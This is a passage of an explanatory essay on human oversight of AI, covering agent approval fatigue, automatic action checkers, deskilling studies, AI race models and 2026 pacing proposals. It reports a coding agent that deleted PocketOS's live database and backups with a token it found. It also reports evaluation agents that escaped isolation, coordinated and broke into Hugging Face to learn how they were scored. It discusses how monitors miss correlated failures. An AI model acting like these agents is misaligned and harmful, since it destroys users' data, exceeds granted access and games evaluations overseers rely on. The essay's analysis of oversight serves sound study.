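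International rules face the same problem. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in 2026. The convention's members, which include countries developing these weapons, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

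AI can also reduce human judgement when it only identifies targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant before they approved a strike. The report relied on unnamed officers, and the Israeli military disputed it, saying that the system was a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they had less time than the Patriot crew, even though no missile was coming towards them, because their commanders wanted so many targets.

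In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might eventually be necessary. The department said it had no plans for either use, but insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

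The department reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out. But its own directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a promise to stay within the law would not guarantee that a person could stop those weapons in time.

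## AI agents: approval by people who cannot keep up

A Patriot crew had about a minute to judge one alarm. People who supervise AI agents often have more time for each decision, but they face far more decisions, nearly all about harmless actions. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, edit several and run commands on the user's computer. Most of those commands are routine, but one could delete something irreplaceable.

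Much of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of agent actions on the company's interface for outside developers around the start of 2026.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have several chances to intervene. Before work starts, they can ask it for a plan and approve or reject it. Until August 2026, the agent by default showed a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file, and waited for the user's approval. While it works, users can follow a log of its actions and interrupt it. When it has finished, they can review its changes before putting them into a live product. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can still undo most bad changes at that point, but they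 can't take back confidential data the agent has sent to a stranger.

### Six hundred actions an hour

Suppose a firm's agents together take 600 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The reviewer can judge 120 an hour, a fifth of the total. If the agents have to wait for approval, they slow to 120 actions an hour, and the firm loses four-fifths of their speed. If they don't wait, nobody reviews the other 480.

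The table compares some ways to deal with this. It assumes that reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous actions they read.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Agents' actions per hour | Dangerous actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents wait for one reviewer | 1 | 120 | 90% |
| One reviewer checks a random fifth | 1 | 600 | 18% |
| Five reviewers check everything | 5 | 600 | 90% |
| One reviewer checks only the 60 riskiest | 1 | 600 | 90%, if all the dangerous ones are among the 60 |

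Five reviewers are enough only if they never take a break, and the firm needs ten as soon as it doubles its agents. Checking a random 20% of actions takes much less work and works well against recurring faults. If an agent makes the same mistake ten times, the sample has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of including it at least once. But a single disastrous action has an 80% chance of going unread.

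The last arrangement lets agents read files and make reversible edits without approval, which leaves the reviewer a minute for each remaining action. The dangerous actions may be fewer still. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate the firm would have about five irreversible actions an hour, and the reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each. The estimate is rough, because a Claude model classified the actions without seeing their full context. The firm would also have to recognise those five actions before they took effect.

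### Approval fatigue

The assumed 90% is generous. People who have to approve one prompt after another tend to stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, so they do refuse when they have something worth reading, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

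A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

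The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers used a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline could be a difference between testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would miss most of them. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, five who read all 600 actions between them would stop fewer than one attentive reviewer who reads a random fifth.

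Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

In Anthropic's earlier usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.) Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

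That is plausible, and the interruptions suggest that these users are still looking, but they don't show that the users catch more dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Also, once the prompts are gone, someone who used to steer an agent by refusing them has to interrupt it instead. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but some were much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than people can usually watch a quiet display effectively.

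### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats approval fatigue as one step in a broader argument. People who use an agent have to supervise it while finishing their own work. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that it will do what its plan describes. Deskilling then makes them worse at spotting mistakes. In the researchers' words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's irony from people who run machines to people who approve a machine's decisions.

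They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could favour agents that produce such summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

The evidence gets weaker with each step. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, at least within a single session. For the claim about skills, Mitchell and her colleagues rely mostly on users' own reports and on studies of other kinds of work. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model, which is little evidence about whether they could catch an agent's mistakes a month later. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, since people are known to prefer chatbots that agree with them, but nobody has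 shown that approvals by tired users have made an agent harder to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also expect agents to improve too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is good, but Anthropic's usage data show that people do change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. It is still unclear whether they become better or worse at it.

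### Colonoscopy doctors after routine AI use

The best-known measurement of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

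Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. The later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

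But the comparison was not randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience would lose a skill within three months. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something.

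A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
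| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before using AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Rate after using AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| Timing of the later examinations | While doctors still used AI for other patients | After AI had been withdrawn |

The Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss, but probably not one as large as Poland's. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. For Norway's experienced doctors, the estimate was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The comparison is imperfect because the studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit Osmani's explanation about habits.

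Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is also cautious, treating the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, not as proof. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, calls its results reassuring. AI also has clear benefits while it is switched on. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always uses AI might therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors become worse at finding them unaided, but those doctors would then be a weaker fallback when the tool fails.

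These doctors were all doing by hand a task they had done for years, and none was supervising an agent. The studies can therefore show whether a practised skill fades, but not how fast a programmer loses the ability to judge code written by an agent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, a programming agent working on a routine task deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, under the name lifeof_jer.

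According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent encountered mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting the storage volume that held the data. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this. The Verge advises some caution about the details, because part of the account comes from the agent's own "confession". A language model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

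TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* points out that PocketOS had given the agent access to live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment. So the company had chosen to take some risk, but did not know how large it was. The agent deleted the production database and backups in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though the company eventually recovered its data.

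A permission prompt would have held the command until someone answered, but that person would have had to see the danger in a command that looked like part of an ordinary repair. A token without permission to delete the volume would have protected the data however tired the person was. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, Crane blames Railway as well as the agent. He has a point, because backups are not much use if one command can delete them along with the original data.

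### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models where Mitchell and Ghosh both work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that five agents had also run commands on its own research computers on 19 July (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, 2026).

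OpenAI's staff knew they were testing agents on hacking tasks, but the isolation they relied on had failed. The public learned how many agents were involved only when METR reported it, more than five weeks after the events of 19 July. Reading every action as it happened would have been impractical. If each of the 700 agents took one action a minute and a reviewer needed 30 seconds per action, OpenAI would have needed 350 reviewers working at once.

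Stopping the agents would not have taken 350 people, though. Ending the evaluation would presumably have stopped them all, but someone first had to know there was a reason to end it. Only OpenAI could do so, while Hugging Face could only defend or disconnect its own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents which interact across organisations can cause failures beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. It also lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of using many agents together.

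### What Article 14 asks of people

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. A programming agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk.

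The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Critics object that the law lists abilities that people may not have. Mitchell and her colleagues think such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically do all this at every decision. For example, overseers must stay alert to automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not make a person immune to it. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in using AI were still misled by its wrong advice, though he considers the evidence limited. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible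 for preventing harm but have no real means to do it.

These criticisms apply more to how companies may carry out Article 14 than to its wording. The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it puts much of the burden on the system's designers. The word "effective" could make the law quite strict, because a company whose reviewers caught only one dangerous action in seven would struggle to call its oversight effective. But somebody would have to measure that rate. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which regulators can at least test.

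They also think oversight usually needs several layers. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns over days or weeks and have the system retrained or redesigned. People are better suited to this slower work because it does not require them to react within seconds, but it comes too late to prevent the first irreversible mistake.

### Automatic checks

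To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic has another AI model review the agent's actions. In August 2026 it made this arrangement, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscription plans. The reviewing model compares each proposed action with what the user asked for, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. The agent then tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

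The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%, and did equally well early and late in a session. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the automatic check alone.

The check did worse on agents' real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. For the firm with 600 an hour, that would be two or three an hour, which one reviewer could easily look into. Anthropic advises against using the check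 in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

An automatic check may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for this problem. If b is the chance that the agent makes a mistake in a given situation and t is the chance that the checker misses it, the share of situations that end in an undetected mistake is the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the agent are also hard for the checker.

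Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent makes a mistake on 1% of easy tasks and 19% of hard ones, and the checker misses 1% of mistakes on easy tasks and 19% on hard ones. Both rates average 10%, so if the failures were unrelated, 1% of tasks would end in an undetected mistake. The actual figure is about 1.8% (half of 0.01 × 0.01 plus half of 0.19 × 0.19), because the agent and the checker both fail more often on hard tasks. Similarly, the same interference misled two Patriot batteries, so their errors were not independent.

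Ghanem suggests testing whether a checker misses more of the agent's own mistakes than mistakes from elsewhere. Anthropic's check missed 17% of Claude's real oversteps but only 11% of the planted commands. This is weak evidence that it does, because the tests used different kinds of cases and probably different versions of the check. Using a model from another company as the checker might help, though models trained on similar data can miss the same mistakes. Conventional software that enforces a fixed rule fails in different ways from a language model, but it covers only the faults that someone wrote a rule for.

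### Limiting permissions and keeping people in practice

Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This protects against mistakes that neither a person nor an automatic check would recognise, and it would have saved PocketOS's database. But an agent without access to live systems cannot repair them, and a firm can limit access properly only if it knows what its tokens and passwords allow. Ghanem would give agents more freedom where mistakes are minor, reversible and easy to detect, and less where an attacker might interfere. In that scheme, people would still decide what the software should do, answer for the results and be able to shut it down. Except in an emergency, they could do these things without having to work as fast as the agents.

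People would also need to stay good at the work. Mitchell and her colleagues recommend that people regularly do some of it without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. If the Norwegian doctors kept their skills because they went back to working without AI, regular practice without it might be enough, but neither colonoscopy study tested that.

Their most practical proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of baggage. Suppose one real action in 5,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who checks 120 actions an hour sees a dangerous one about every 42 hours and may well have stopped expecting it. Planting a harmless imitation in every hundred actions would give the reviewer more than one an hour to catch, and would let the firm count how many its staff miss. But managers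 could misuse the results to rank or punish employees, as the researchers acknowledge, and reviewers might learn to spot the imitations instead of real dangers.

All of this takes time away from other work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with, but a manager who sees that figure will find it hard to justify going back to slow approvals or setting aside an afternoon a week for programming without AI.

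## AI developers: safety checks under competition

AI developers also have to decide how much safety checking to do. A developer can spend months testing a new model for dangerous abilities and improving its safeguards, but a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. This is the two-firm game with much higher stakes, because the winner could gain far more than a year's profit and a failure could harm people everywhere.

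### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. At a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

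A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.6, so each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.6, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.006. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where the two are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

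With n teams, safety settles at µ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. Five teams in the same situation each choose 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. Each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so the extra danger does less to reduce its expected payoff.

Knowing about rivals can make this worse. Suppose both teams know that one of them is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, and for that team a chance of success of about 30% is better than losing. The leader is secure only at 0.2, where its rival would have to give up all precautions to catch it. The average gap between two such teams is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

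The table gives the chance of disaster at µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every row of the table. Adding teams raises it in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

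Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, and it has only one round, so the teams cannot make an agreement and then check whether the others keep it.

### What later models change

The 2013 model assumes that a disaster hurts all the firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead assumes that the risk-takers lose all their benefits, which gives a team more reason to be careful. This difference may matter less than one would expect, since *To regulate or not* (2019) found in a similar model that the conditions favouring safe development stayed the same when the participants shared the risk.

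In that model, adding teams also increases risk in a simpler way, by making it more likely that one of them is reckless and wins. If each team independently has a 10% chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two teams and 41% with five.

The effect of knowing a rival's capabilities changes when teams can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep holding back. Both results are plausible, because knowing that a rival is close encourages a firm to cut corners when neither is restrained, but firms that have agreed to slow down need to know that the other is doing so.

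*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players choosing between safe and unsafe development responded mainly to the private risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. The researchers varied the maximum private risk, and each game ran for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Falling behind was the main driver of unsafe choices. A game is weak evidence about a company with a board and a legal department, but Boeing also dropped its preference for a new aircraft once it was losing orders to Airbus.

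### What developers' policies allow

Large AI developers publish policies listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require. Several of these policies make exceptions for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

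Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar footnote in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

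Each company has a sensible reason for such a clause. If a rival has already released a dangerous system, holding back a somewhat safer one may protect nobody. But if every developer may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions limit this, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Anthropic's main commitment since 2023 had been to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, released in February 2026, no longer made that promise unilaterally, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the same case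 to Time magazine. This is the clearest documented example of a developer loosening a safety commitment because of competition, but Anthropic also added regular public risk reports that outsiders can check.

Other changes are harder to interpret. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models of that kind so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that the company was hurrying to beat a rival.

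### How much time testers get

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight unnamed people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models. One of these people said that testers of GPT-4 had discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient.

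When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, so o3 might be more capable than the results suggested.

Testing times have probably become shorter, but it is less clear that testing has become worse. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what used to take a team weeks. But they can't find dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the two-month delay with GPT-4, if the account is right, suggests that some dangers take people a while to find.

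Developers also sometimes hold models back instead of putting speed first. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that in November the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, or how well a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

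### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers now use their models to build the next ones. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this speeds up research. Anthropic addressed the question in its February 2026 risk report, partly by surveying its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

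METR then got access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the finding. Five days after the assessment was published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than its observations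 of current ones.

When development speeds up, the same safety tests take up a larger share of the time between improvements. Suppose a developer makes a major improvement every 26 weeks and needs eight weeks to test the new model. Testing takes 31% of that time. If the next improvement takes only 13 weeks, the same tests take 62%, and the developer would have to finish them in four weeks to keep the share at 31%.

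AI can speed up some of the tests too, but it is less likely to speed up an outside review by much, since people have to read the evidence, question the company and agree on a conclusion. METR published its criticism of the February report more than two months after the report's date. Testing before release also comes too late if the company is already using the model internally to build its successor.

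### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to slow down together until they had made progress on safety.

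Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan the same month. He wanted companies to host outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI development together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The White House then announced an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

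On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Landymore, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of what Amodei proposes for all developers. The wait may be shorter because Anthropic would lose ground to competitors by waiting alone.

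A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures improved. The proposed measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that developers commit not to exceed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could better understand and monitor their models.

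### Whether perplexity can serve as a speed limit

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one-eighth, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one-quarter, its perplexity falls to 4. Real models predict pieces of words, and the calculation averages over all of them. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss has fallen steadily from one generation of models to the next, and two companies could compare their models by this single number.

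In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected to a limit on loss, although he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. A limit on loss does not capture what the second stage adds, so Kaplan expects it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how much reinforcement learning can add by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

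Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, and so would appear to be within the limit. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behave the same way, an improvement that now takes six months would take about eleven and a half under a fixed limit. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly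 once developers had a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training. Halving the speed of progress would still usefully double the time available for safety checks, but a limit on perplexity alone would not stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability.

### Objections to slowing down

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The charge is somewhat plausible for compulsory assessments and embedded evaluators, because a large company can afford these more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would bind the company with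 the strongest model first and give the others time to catch up.

But a limit that lets other companies catch up with the leader could make the race more dangerous once the limit ends. In the 2013 model, a leader whose capability everyone knows can be only as careful about safety as its lead allows.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to write and enforce the rules, but not much of an argument against having rules.

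The most serious objection is that careful developers would lose to careless ones. Amodei himself rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the nearest rival is four months behind and doesn't slow down, a developer that pauses for six months gives up its lead and delays the arrival of dangerous AI by only four months. But the same fear can be used to justify almost any risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, in which case the most optimistic of them will tend to go first.

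Some people expect the market to reward safety without an agreement. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. This is his own impression, and he has a stake in the claim, but the effect is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, but they can hardly tell whether a developer spent three days or three months looking for a danger that has never occurred.

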